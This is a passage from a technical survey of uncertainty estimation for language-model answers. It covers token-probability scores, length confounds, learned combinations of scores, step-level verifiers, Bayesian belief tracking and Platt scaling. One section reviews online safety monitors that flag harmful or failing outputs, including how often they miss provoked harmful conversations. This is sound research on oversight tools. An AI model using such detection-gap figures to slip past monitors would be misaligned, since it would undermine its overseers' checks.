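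Qiao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering sets. On average, the AUROC of Lowest Span Confidence was 0.15 to 0.18 higher than that of perplexity, depending on how they labelled the answers, and about 0.04 higher than that of the minimum. The minimum was better in some cases, such as Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions.

The method was much weaker on longer texts. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people marked the false passages. Lowest Span Confidence had an AUROC of 0.587 on this dataset, compared with 0.473 for perplexity and 0.428 for the minimum, both worse than random ranking. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic mean within each pair with a geometric mean, the AUROC dropped below 0.39. A long text has many places where a low value can occur, so a single odd word can determine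 the score.

### Evidence across long reasoning

For mathematics problems, Ma and colleagues recommend averaging over the tokens of the entire response, including the reasoning, rather than those of the final answer alone. They compared arithmetic and geometric means over both sets of tokens, using five models and three datasets (GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard). They used the means directly as confidences, without fitting a calibration map.

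The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower expected calibration error than the mean over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the error was 0.053 over the whole response and 0.166 over the answer tokens. With geometric means, the whole response had the lower error in 14 of 15 combinations.

These results do not show that the whole-response mean separates true answers from false ones better. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 93.8% of GSM8K problems, and its answer-token mean had a calibration error of 0.062, exactly its error rate, as happens when a model gives every final answer a probability near 1. Any somewhat lower score will be closer to the true accuracy, even if it is equally low for right and wrong answers.

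The same caution applies to the geometric mean, which had a lower calibration error than the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues suggest that occasional improbable steps are evidence of mistakes, but the geometric mean would probably have had a lower error even if they were not, because it can never exceed the arithmetic mean and the models were overconfident on this dataset.

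Ma and colleagues conclude that many small differences in token probability add up over the response. Their better evidence is a plot of token probabilities along the response. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the moving averages for correct and incorrect solutions overlap at the start, where many responses use similar phrases, and then separate, tending to rise in correct solutions and fall in incorrect ones. But the plot averages over many responses, so sharp dips at different places in different responses would produce a similar picture.

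The same words can also look more or less certain depending on what precedes them, which is a problem for any fixed scale of uncertainty. *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer two-step questions, then scored the second answer twice, once after the first step and once after a direct question with the first answer filled in. The model was more confident in the second answer after the first step in 64% of 1,042 cases. This happened with both correct and incorrect first answers, so a wrong step can make what follows look reliable.

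LoRU, short for local relative uncertainty, responds by comparing each token with its recent neighbours. The rank of a token is the share of the previous 20 tokens that had lower uncertainty, with ties counting half. Zhang and colleagues use these ranks in three aggregation rules:

- The single-span rule finds the five consecutive tokens with the highest average rank and averages their uncertainty.
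- The block rule cuts the text into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the highest-ranked token from each, and averages the uncertainty of these tokens.
- The sentence rule keeps every token but gives more weight to sentences with high ranks.

In the headline result, LoRU improved AUROC in 76.9% of 65 settings, with an average relative gain of 5.5%, but this counts the best LoRU rule in each setting, chosen after seeing the results. There were three rules in 26 settings and two in the other 39. If each rule had an independent 50% chance of beating the original score, at least one would do so in 80% of the settings on average. The rules share much of their input, so the true chance level is lower, but the 76.9% figure still gives little indication of how any one rule would perform. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and find no rule that is best everywhere.

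On MuSiQue, a set of four-step factual questions, the block rule improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and original score, but the resulting rankings were still poor. For the largest model and an uncertainty measure based on perturbing its weights, the AUROC rose from 0.377 to 0.401, which is worse than random.

Relying on a single span could work very badly on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B with the same uncertainty measure on problems from three years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Averaging over all tokens gave AUROCs of 0.817, 0.610 and 0.871 for the three years, the block rule gave 0.799, 0.648 and 0.879, and the single-span rule gave 0.598, 0.363 and 0.357. Each year has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the single-span rule scored much lower than the other two every year.

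The block rule may outperform the single-span rule because it keeps more tokens or because it takes them from all parts of the text. A control experiment separated the two effects. On the AIME problems, keeping more tokens raised AUROC by 0.188 on average, and spreading them out added only 0.002. On DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions, the corresponding gains were 0.052 and 0.025. The number of tokens mattered more than their spread, at least for this uncertainty measure.

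Much of the disagreement about peaks comes from testing different kinds of text. A short factual answer often depends on one name or date, and uncertainty tends to rise at that point. In the MuSiQue responses, the median entropy at the first mention of an intermediate answer was 1.8 to 3.4 times the median for the response, depending on the model. In mathematical reasoning, many numbers and symbols have low entropy because they follow from the preceding lines, whether or not those lines are correct. A single peak in such text is therefore weak evidence, so a score needs to combine many tokens.

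How well each signal works also depends on the kind of error. Xu and colleagues separated errors in a single number, name or claim from broader failures, such as incoherent or off-topic answers. On single errors, TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.763 for total log-likelihood. On broader failures, TRACE+ fell to 0.744, below total log-likelihood at 0.767. The fixed TRACE formula, which combines a peak with two measures of the whole answer, reached 0.796 on both. Such a combination is a sensible default when the likely kind of error is unknown, though it would need separate testing on long reasoning.

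### Answer length as a confound

If wrong answers tend to be longer, a score can rank answers well just by measuring length. The sum of surprisals partly measures length because every additional token adds to it. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this direct effect, so comparing the two versions shows how much it contributes. In Xu and colleagues' results on MLQA, total log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.812, while its length-adjusted version, the geometric mean, had 0.694. On TruthfulQA, their AUROCs were equal.

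TRACE+ includes the logarithm of answer length among its features. Without it, the average AUROC on the four tasks fell from 0.792 to 0.757. That is about the same as total log-likelihood and below the 0.772 of the fixed TRACE formula, which is not trained on labels. Removing any other feature group that Xu and colleagues tested lowered the average by at most 0.006. In a second experiment with seven other models, removing length lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.792.

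Xu and colleagues address the concern that TRACE+ only measures answer length by testing it within groups of short, medium and long answers. If the concern were right, TRACE+ should lose its advantage when all answers in a group are similarly long.

| Score | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.717 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.737 | 0.748 | 0.740 |
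| MARS (weights tokens by meaning) | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.752 |
| TRACE | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.741 |
| TRACE+ | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.741 |

TRACE+ stayed ahead of total log-likelihood by 0.024 to 0.031 in every group, close to its overall lead of 0.034. This is evidence that it uses more than length. According to the paper's text, TRACE+ had the highest AUROC in all three groups, but the paper's own figures show MARS ahead for long answers. Answer length also still varied within each group, and TRACE+ kept its length feature. Removing that feature within each group would have been a stricter check.

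The fixed TRACE formula seems less dependent on length. Xu and colleagues divided the sum of surprisals by $T$ raised to powers from 0 (which leaves the sum unchanged) to 1 (which gives the mean), and the AUROC stayed between 0.766 and 0.773. Length probably still has some influence, since a longer answer has more windows in which a high peak can occur.

Answer length can also affect the results through the truth labels. Qiao and colleagues used two labelling rules, one of which counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer scored at least 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words appears in the reference, so it scores 0.29 and is labelled wrong. Such labels favour any score that treats long answers as risky. Lowest Span Confidence tends to do this,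 because the lowest confidence among an answer's word pairs tends to fall as the answer grows. This may explain part of its large lead over perplexity, whose AUROC was below 0.5 on some of these datasets. The other rule, which requires the whole answer to match the reference closely in meaning, could have a similar bias. RAGTruth's human labels avoid this problem, and Lowest Span Confidence kept its lead there, although its AUROC was low.

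Gabriel and Wang found that first-token confidence had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.25 with answer length. Wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, which could produce this correlation even if length itself had no effect. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation almost vanished on PopQA, at −0.02 to −0.04, but was still about −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

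Answer length is a legitimate predictor of truthfulness if the relation between them holds wherever the score is used. That relation is fragile, because an instruction to answer in full sentences can change the length of every answer without changing its accuracy. Anyone who reports an AUROC for a new score can guard against this by also reporting the AUROC of length alone.

### Learned combinations of scores

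With labelled answers, one can learn how to weigh several scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ instead of choosing among them. The simplest method is logistic regression, which fits the weights in

$$P(z = 1) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k\right)$$

TRACE+ uses labelled answers to learn how to weight the signals. The weights affect how answers rank as well as their probabilities, so learning them can improve AUROC, but they can also fit noise. With 5% of the answers labelled, TRACE+ had an average AUROC of 0.739, below the 0.772 of the label-free TRACE. The two were about equal at 20%, with 0.778 for TRACE+ and 0.775 for TRACE, and TRACE+ reached 0.792 at 35%. The labelled samples were especially small on TruthfulQA, where 5% is about 41 answers, of which only about four would be correct.

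Chauhan and colleagues studied when such combinations help, testing four commercial models on trivia, mathematics, reading comprehension, programming and longer factual texts. They compared logistic regression, a weighted average and two decision-tree methods. For short answers, the inputs included six token-probability scores, measures of agreement among ten additional answers, and the model's own assessment of its answer. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, often with as few as 100 to 200 labelled answers. They chose the best single score using the test answers, which favours the single score and is not possible in practice.

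The advantage of combining scores mostly disappeared when all the scores came from the original answer's token probabilities. The six scores were the product, the geometric mean, the minimum, the average margin, and two versions of entropy. Combining them beat the best single token score in only 11 of 20 settings. They all summarize the same probabilities, so they tend to fail on the same answers. Combining scores based only on the text of the additional answers helped in 19 of 20 settings.

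The quality of the token probabilities also varied greatly between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best single token score had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro's token scores gave 0.539, so they contained hardly any useful information. For the same model, agreement among additional answers reached 0.845.

A new score adds little if it measures much the same thing as the existing ones. Gabriel and Wang combined first-token confidence with agreement among sampled answers, two signals with an average correlation of 0.67, and AUROC rose by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. When Xu and colleagues added TRACE's components to TokenSAR, which weights tokens by their relevance to the meaning, AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.781. But adding TokenSAR to TRACE+ raised AUROC only from 0.792 to 0.796, and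 adding minimum probability, the geometric mean and the share of improbable tokens lowered it to 0.787.

For a system that can generate only one answer per question, these results favour a fixed formula such as TRACE until a few hundred labelled answers are available. Learned weights are then worth trying, particularly with features that record where uncertainty occurs. If the system can generate ten more answers per question, a combination of signals that includes how much those answers agree is usually better.

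## Step-level signals and estimates made before the answer is finished

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. An estimate made partway through lets a system stop a failing attempt, start again or pass the question to a stronger model. Making this estimate is harder than scoring a finished answer because it requires predicting text the model has not written yet.

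### Steps and their signals

A step is a stretch of text long enough to judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions into steps at blank lines. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) cuts its longest solutions into windows of tokens. A step can also be a sentence or one turn of a conversation. A prefix is the text up to the end of a step.

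Token signals can be aggregated within a step, for example by taking the lowest token probability. Other signals are available for steps but not for single tokens. A verifier, often called a process reward model, is a separate model that takes the question and the prefix and returns a score after each step. A probe is a small classifier trained on the generating model's hidden states, the vectors that model computes for each token. Song and colleagues also cluster similar hidden states and record each step's cluster.

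The signals that take the least compute are markers in the text. Song and colleagues search for strings such as "wait" and "mistake" (correction), "double-check" (verification), "not sure" (uncertainty) and "final answer" (commitment). The method is crude because it ignores context. For example, one of the correction strings is "fix", so a mention of "a fixed point" would count as a correction.

### A correct step and a correct answer

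A step's score can estimate whether the step is correct, or it can estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues from here:

$$v_t = P(z = 1 \mid x, \text{steps } 1, \dots, t)$$

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as $v_t$. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead scores a prefix by whether it contains an error, so every prefix that extends a wrong one is also wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" for both.

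Step correctness and $v_t$ can differ widely. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 but usually checks its arithmetic, the step is wrong, but $v_t$ may still be 0.7. On an olympiad problem, $v_t$ may be only 0.1 after a correct first step because most of the difficult work remains. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) separates a prefix's contribution from the problem's difficulty by comparing the chance of a solution with and without the prefix.

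Researchers usually estimate $v_t$ by letting a model complete the prefix several times and counting the correct final answers. Many also use these counts to label steps as correct or incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight completions per step and at first counted a step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. If each completion has a 10% chance of success after a correct step, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labelled incorrect. If a model recovers from an incorrect step 20% of the time, at least one of the eight completions will succeed 83% of the time, and the step will be labelled correct. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns of both mistakes and adds that models that reflect on their own work make it more common for incorrect steps to be labelled correct. Labelling nearly a million steps this way took about 23,000 GPU hours.

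Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared verifiers trained on labels derived from completions with one trained on human judgements of each step. The human-labelled verifier scored 56.5 at finding the first wrong step, while the one trained on completions scored 40.1 despite having more than three times as much data. When the task was to choose the best of eight solutions by their final answers, the verifier trained on completions did slightly better, with 65.9% against 64.9%.

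The target also determines how to combine the scores. If each score is the probability that an individual step is correct, it is reasonable to multiply the scores or take the lowest. Success estimates should not be multiplied, because each already accounts for possible later errors. If $v_t$ is 0.8 after each of five steps, the product is 0.33, but the best estimate is still 0.8. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on completions, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of steps.

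A verifier trained to judge individual steps can be badly calibrated when its scores are read as probabilities that the solution will succeed. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) read the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B this way, though Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had trained it to judge steps. They tested it on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved about 14% of them. The Brier score, measured against success rates from sampled completions, was 0.414, and it fell to 0.069 after they retrained the verifier's output layer on such success rates. Part of the original error was unavoidable because the verifier has no information about which model will finish the solution.

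### Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking

Song and colleagues' method, Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking, estimates $v_t$ from the signals $s_1, \dots, s_t$. It assumes that a solution is always in one of two hidden states, high reliability (H) or low reliability (L), and updates the probability of H after each step.

The method needs the likelihoods $\ell_H(s)$ and $\ell_L(s)$, which are how often a signal value $s$ occurs in each state. By default, Song and colleagues estimate them by giving every prefix of a calibration solution the label of its final answer, then counting how often each signal value occurs under each label. If a correction marker appears at 10% of the steps in correct solutions and 40% of the steps in incorrect ones, its likelihood ratio $\ell_H/\ell_L$ is 0.25. Because the labels depend only on the final answer, the method cannot locate the first wrong step.

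Let $b_{t-1}$ be the belief in H after the previous step. Between steps, the solution may move from H to L with probability $e$ or from L to H with probability $c$, so the belief before the new signal is

$$m_t = (1-e)\,b_{t-1} + c\,(1-b_{t-1}).$$

At the first step, $m_1$ is a fixed starting belief. Bayes' rule then gives

$$b_t = \frac{\ell_H(s_t)\,m_t}{\ell_H(s_t)\,m_t + \ell_L(s_t)\,(1-m_t)}.$$

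Dividing by the corresponding expression for L and taking logarithms turns the update into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{b_t}{1-b_t} = \ln\frac{m_t}{1-m_t} + \ln\frac{\ell_H(s_t)}{\ell_L(s_t)}$$

Each step therefore adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. If the state never switches, the final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the sum of these log-likelihood ratios.

The following example uses invented likelihood ratios and a starting belief of 0.5. The last column assumes a 10% chance of switching in either direction between steps.

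| Step | Likelihood ratio | Its logarithm | Belief without switching | Belief with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up an equation | 2 | +0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2. "Wait, that's a mistake" | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 3. Checks the new result | 3 | +1.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Without switching, the odds go from 1 to 2, then 0.5, then 1.5. Switching pulls the probability towards 0.5 before each new signal, so older evidence gradually loses weight.

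The belief in H differs from the probability of a correct answer because some solutions in state H end wrongly and some in state L end correctly. If 85% of calibration answers in H and 20% in L were correct, a final belief of 0.61 would give a probability of 0.61 × 0.85 + 0.39 × 0.20, or about 0.60, that the answer is correct. Song and colleagues describe this conversion but use the unconverted belief by default.

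### Correlated steps

The update assumes that the signals are independent given the state. Signals from successive prefixes violate this assumption because the prefixes share most of their text. Suppose an early step gives weak evidence, a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the next 39 scores only repeat it. From a starting belief of 0.5, the correct belief is 0.55. Applying the ratio 40 times instead gives odds of about 1,470 to 1 and a belief above 0.999. Allowing a 10% chance that the state switches at each step would limit the belief to 0.70, which is still too high.

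Partial correlation has a similar effect. Suppose that the scores follow normal distributions with the same variance in correct and incorrect solutions, that the two means differ by the same amount at every step, and that the scores at any two steps have correlation $\rho$. For $T$ steps, the correct sum of log-likelihood ratios is the naive sum divided by $1 + (T-1)\rho$. With 40 steps and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 20.5, which reduces a naive sum of 6 to 0.29. Starting from even odds, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.57.

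If all solutions have the same number of steps, this division does not change their order, so the naive sum ranks them as well as the correct one does and only its probabilities are wrong. Solutions of different lengths need different divisors, so the naive sum can also rank them incorrectly. Because Song and colleagues acknowledge that their signals are highly correlated and that the model is misspecified, they test its output against outcomes rather than rely on its formal probabilities.

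### Results on mathematics problems

Song and colleagues tested the tracker on GSM8K, AIME 2025, olympiad problems from RIMO-N, and MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to the best standard baseline, which could be the latest score, an average, or a learned combination of score and length. It also shows the change in Brier score relative to a moving average of the scores, where a negative change is an improvement.

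| Problems and model | AUROC, scores only | AUROC, text markers | Brier score, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | −0.007 | +0.056 | −0.010 |
| MATH-500 level 1, 1.5B | −0.004 | +0.031 | −0.026 |
| MATH-500 level 5, 7B | +0.017 | +0.110 | −0.156 |
| RIMO-N, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | −0.043 | +0.030 | −0.163 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen3-14B | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.123 |
| AIME 2025, 14B | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.182 |

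Tracking verifier-like scores alone improved the Brier score in every row, but AUROC only for the 7B model on level 5. The moving average is a weak comparison for probabilities because it appears to be uncalibrated, since Song and colleagues list a calibrated moving average separately. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from fitting to labelled answers rather than from tracking. They acknowledge that the tracker's advantage is less consistent against a calibrated version of the latest score.

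Text markers raised AUROC by 0.110 with the 7B model on the hardest MATH-500 problems (134 questions, four solutions each). On AIME 2025, no type of signal beat the baselines, which already captured the useful information in scores and length.

The gain of 0.110 could come from the markers or from how the tracker accumulates them. Song and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary logistic classifier on the same scores, lengths and marker counts and added it to the baselines. The gain fell to 0.069 but was still positive in 49 of 50 random splits. They also compared a tracker that used both scores and markers with one that used only the last step's signals. Accumulation raised AUROC by 0.103, but the 95% interval ran from −0.030 to 0.209. Across eight such comparisons with different signals and problems, only one interval excluded zero. The evidence that markers help is therefore stronger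 than the evidence that Bayesian accumulation helps.

Early estimates were poor. On the level 5 problems, AUROC rose from 0.500 (chance level) after 5% of the solution to 0.586 after 25%, 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. On RIMO-N, stopping solutions with low beliefs saved about half of the computation spent on incorrect solutions, but this rule also flagged 45% to 51% of the correct ones.

Song and colleagues also checked some beliefs against four sampled completions per prefix. The tracker had a lower Brier score than the raw signal in all three settings. But with DeepSeek-Qwen-14B on RIMO-N, where the average success rate was 33%, its Brier score was 0.247. Predicting 33% for every prefix would have done better, scoring at most 0.222.

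### Alarms from a single threshold

A simpler monitor, from *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), raises an alarm at the first step whose verifier score falls below a fixed threshold $\lambda$. This is the minimum rule applied to steps, since an answer triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below $\lambda$. The rule does not accumulate scores across steps, but each score already depends on the whole prefix.

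They choose $\lambda$ to limit false alarms, meaning alarms on correct answers. With $n$ correct calibration answers and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, they take the largest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of those answers that trigger an alarm. With 99 correct answers and a tolerance of 20%, at most 19 may do so. If new answers come from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate then stays within the tolerance on average over possible calibration sets. The rate has to cover whole answers, because small risks add up over steps. If each of 40 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a third of correct answers would trigger one. This is one reason why good ranking may not be enough for an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence from another monitor,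 PrefixGuard, that a signal can rank well and still give poor first alarms when the tolerance is low.

The main rival in the experiments was e-valuator, which Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, designed to use the full history. After each step, it estimates

$$M_t = \frac{P(s_1, \dots, s_t \mid z = 0)}{P(s_1, \dots, s_t \mid z = 1)}$$

and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. Like belief tracking, e-valuator uses a likelihood ratio, but it fits a separate classifier to the score history at each step, so it does not have to assume that steps are independent.

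Schirmer and colleagues tested both the threshold and e-valuator on competition mathematics, using the verifier from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. With a 20% tolerance, each method caught about 80% of Mistral-7B's incorrect solutions, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold caught about 75% and e-valuator 76%. The threshold also raised alarms earlier, after about 40% of the solution for Haiku, compared with 49% for e-valuator.

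History mattered more in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. The threshold caught 32% of the harmful conversations, and e-valuator caught 54%. The threshold's alarms came earlier on average, but this average covers only the conversations the threshold caught, which may have been the obvious ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that e-valuator caught more failures than a threshold on the verifier's score across six datasets and three agents, even when the threshold was calibrated. Their verifiers also took the whole history as input, so that alone cannot explain why the threshold did so well in the later study. Whether typical scores change from step to step may be part of the reason, since a single threshold ignores such changes, a limitation Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. A threshold is a reasonable first choice when the verifier suits the task,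 but it is worth testing against a history-based method.

The choice of signal made a larger difference. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, the share of Mistral's incorrect solutions caught at a tolerance of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%, compared with 30% for random alarms.

Accumulating token probabilities over time can be even less useful. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) analyse a running sum of $\ln p_t + H_t$, the chosen token's log-probability plus the entropy. If the model samples from the distribution used to compute both terms, the amount added at each step averages zero, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In a confident loop of repeated text, $p_t$ is near 1 and $H_t$ is near 0, so the sum barely moves. On artificial token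 streams, a monitor based on this sum raised alarms on 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops.

A guaranteed false-alarm rate also differs from a probability of truth. Haiku solved 90% of the problems, so among 1,000 of its solutions, a monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate would flag 180 of the 900 correct ones. If it also caught 75 of the 100 incorrect ones, only 29% of the flagged solutions would be wrong. Mistral solved 26% of the problems, so with the same false-alarm rate and 80% of errors caught, 92% of its flagged solutions would be wrong.

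### Estimating harm from sampled completions

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability that a partly written reply will turn out harmful. They build the training data as follows:

1. A model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of its reply to a prompt.
2. From that point, it generates 16 independent completions of up to 512 tokens.
3. A judge model labels each full reply as safe or unsafe.
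4. The share of unsafe replies becomes the target for that prefix.

ProbGuard is a language model trained to predict this share directly, so it doesn't need completions when it is used. For each position, its input includes the average embedding (a vector that encodes meaning) of the 50 most probable tokens, weighted by probability.

After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B on one test set, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014, while the best of 13 other methods had 0.115. The 0.014 is not comparable with an ordinary Brier score, because Huang and colleagues measure error against the share of completions that are unsafe rather than against single outcomes. If half of the completions from a prefix are unsafe, a prediction of 0.5 has no error against that share but a squared error of 0.25 against any single completion. ProbGuard also had an advantage over ready-made safety classifiers because it learned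 from targets made in the same way as the test targets.

The decoder's probabilities contributed only a little to the result. A version given only the chosen tokens had a Brier score of 0.016 on the same test and a slightly lower calibration error. The probabilities helped more on Llama3-8B, where they lowered the Brier score from 0.029 to 0.023. Most of the advantage over other methods seems to come from training on sampled outcomes.

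A target estimated from 16 completions is rough, with a standard error of 0.125 if the true share is 0.5. The safe-or-unsafe verdicts from 16 and 128 completions differed for 3.6% of prefixes.

### Truth in place of harm

Replacing the safety judge with an answer key or a fact-checker would adapt this procedure to truth. The target would then be the share of completions that end in a true answer, as in the mathematics experiments of Park et al. and Song et al. Training could stay the same, but the estimate would behave differently.

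The opening words of a response often show whether a model is refusing a harmful request or complying with it, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a calculation will succeed. The tracker's AUROC, for example, was at chance after 5% of a solution. A judge can also usually recognize harmful instructions from the text alone, but a false birth date looks just like a true one, so the predictor would need some knowledge of the fact or some sign that the model lacks it.

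The share of correct completions also depends on where sampling starts. Before the model writes a birth date, completions may contain different dates, and the share with the correct one reflects how reliable the model is on this question. Once it has written a wrong date, nearly every completion contains that date, and the share drops to about zero unless the model corrects itself. Agreement among completions sampled after the date is therefore no evidence that the date is right. To measure how uncertain the model was, one has to sample from before the date.

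A reply that contains dangerous instructions usually remains harmful whatever follows, but a model can retract a false statement. An estimate of whether the final answer will be true should therefore rise after a successful correction, though a record of whether any step was wrong should still include the error. For an answer with many claims, the label must also specify whether one uncorrected error makes the whole answer false. If one error is enough, the estimated probability of truth will tend to fall as the planned answer gets longer, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

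## Fitting a monotone map from score to probability

A curve fitted to labelled answers can convert any of the scores described so far, from mean surprisal to the belief after the last reasoning step, into the probability that an answer is true. The curve takes one number and returns another, so methods developed for older classifiers work here unchanged. These methods differ mainly in how freely the curve can bend, and therefore in how many labelled answers they need.

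Let $c$ be a confidence score, such as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, or a risk score with its sign changed.

### Why the map should not reverse two scores

A monotone map never gives the riskier of two answers a higher probability of truth. This constraint matches what we expect of a useful score and protects against noise. Suppose 60% of answers with a score of 0.6 are true in the long run, and 70% of those with a score of 0.7. With ten labelled answers at each score, the group scored 0.6 will contain more true answers about a quarter of the time. An unconstrained map would copy this reversal, whereas a monotone map averages it out.

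*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which every calibration answer has a different score. A map can then fit the calibration set perfectly by returning 1 for the score of each true answer and 0 for the score of each false one, but it would do badly on new answers.

The assumption that a higher score means a higher probability of truth can be wrong. Suppose the scores of true answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The scores of false answers are also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, because some are hesitant guesses and others are misconceptions that the model repeats with confidence. If true and false answers are equally common, the probability of truth peaks at 70% at a score of 1.33 and falls to 14% at a score of 4. Mixing small and large models can have a similar effect, as in Reddy and colleagues'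 results on feasible mass.

A simple check is to sort the calibration answers into about five groups by score and compare the groups' accuracy. If accuracy clearly drops from one group to the next higher-scoring one, changing the score or fitting a separate map for each model is usually better than forcing a rising curve through the data.

### Platt scaling

In 1999, John Platt proposed a logistic curve for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores have no fixed range:

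$$q(c) = \sigma(a + bc) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bc)}}$$

Alpay and Alakkad propose the same form for average safe mass. The slope $b$ sets how steep the curve is, and the intercept $a$ shifts it sideways. Kull and colleagues show that this form is exact when the scores of true and false answers are both normal with the same variance. The logarithm of their likelihood ratio is then a straight line in $c$, and its slope is the difference between the two means divided by the variance. For example, means of 2 and 1 with a variance of 0.5 give $b = 2$. The form also suits scores that aren't normal, as long as this logarithm is close to a straight line.

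To fit the curve, one chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize the log loss over the calibration answers:

$$-\sum_i \big[t_i \ln q(c_i) + (1 - t_i)\ln(1 - q(c_i))\big]$$

In the simplest version, the target $t_i$ is the truth label. A probability of 0.9 then gives a log loss of 0.11 if the answer is true and 2.30 if it is false, and a probability of 1 for a false answer gives an infinite loss.

Platt replaced the labels with smoothed targets. With $N_1$ true and $N_0$ false calibration answers, they are

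$$t = \frac{N_1 + 1}{N_1 + 2} \text{ for true answers}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{N_0 + 2} \text{ for false ones.}$$

Smoothed targets matter most when every true answer in a small calibration set happens to score higher than every false one. With plain 0/1 labels, the log loss would keep falling as the curve got steeper, and the fit would approach a jump from 0 to 1. Smoothed targets keep the slope finite.

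Consider eight answers with confidence scores from 1 to 8 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Four are true and four are false, so the targets are 5/6 for true answers and 1/6 for false ones. The fit gives $a = -1.20$ and $b = 0.27$, and the probabilities rise from 0.28 for the lowest score to 0.72 for the highest. With the original 0 and 1 labels as targets, they would rise from 0.18 to 0.82. In a set of 180 true and 20 false answers, the targets are 0.995 and 0.045, so smoothing has much less effect.

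The fitted probabilities can fall outside the two targets when a score is outside the calibration range, although Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) state in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* that the probabilities always lie between the targets. If four true answers all score 1 and four false ones all score −1, the curve returns 5/6 for a score of 1 but 0.96 for a score of 2.

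Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that the fitting problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode mistakenly computed the loss with the same target for every answer. After they fixed this bug, Platt's procedure still caused an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one of two datasets, while their own algorithm caused none.

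If the score $c$ is already a perfectly calibrated probability, the best map leaves it unchanged, but Kull and colleagues point out that no logistic curve in $c$ does this. The curve that matches the identity in height and slope at 0.5 turns 0.9 into 0.83 and 1 into 0.88. Applying Platt scaling to the log-odds of the score, $\operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, fixes this, because $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ then return $c$ itself. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so a program has to cap it first, for example at 0.999.

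On this scale, Platt scaling can also correct a score that counts the same evidence repeatedly. In the earlier example of 40 identical step scores, a slope of 1/40 brings the belief back to 0.55, but a solution with a different number of repeated scores would need a different slope.

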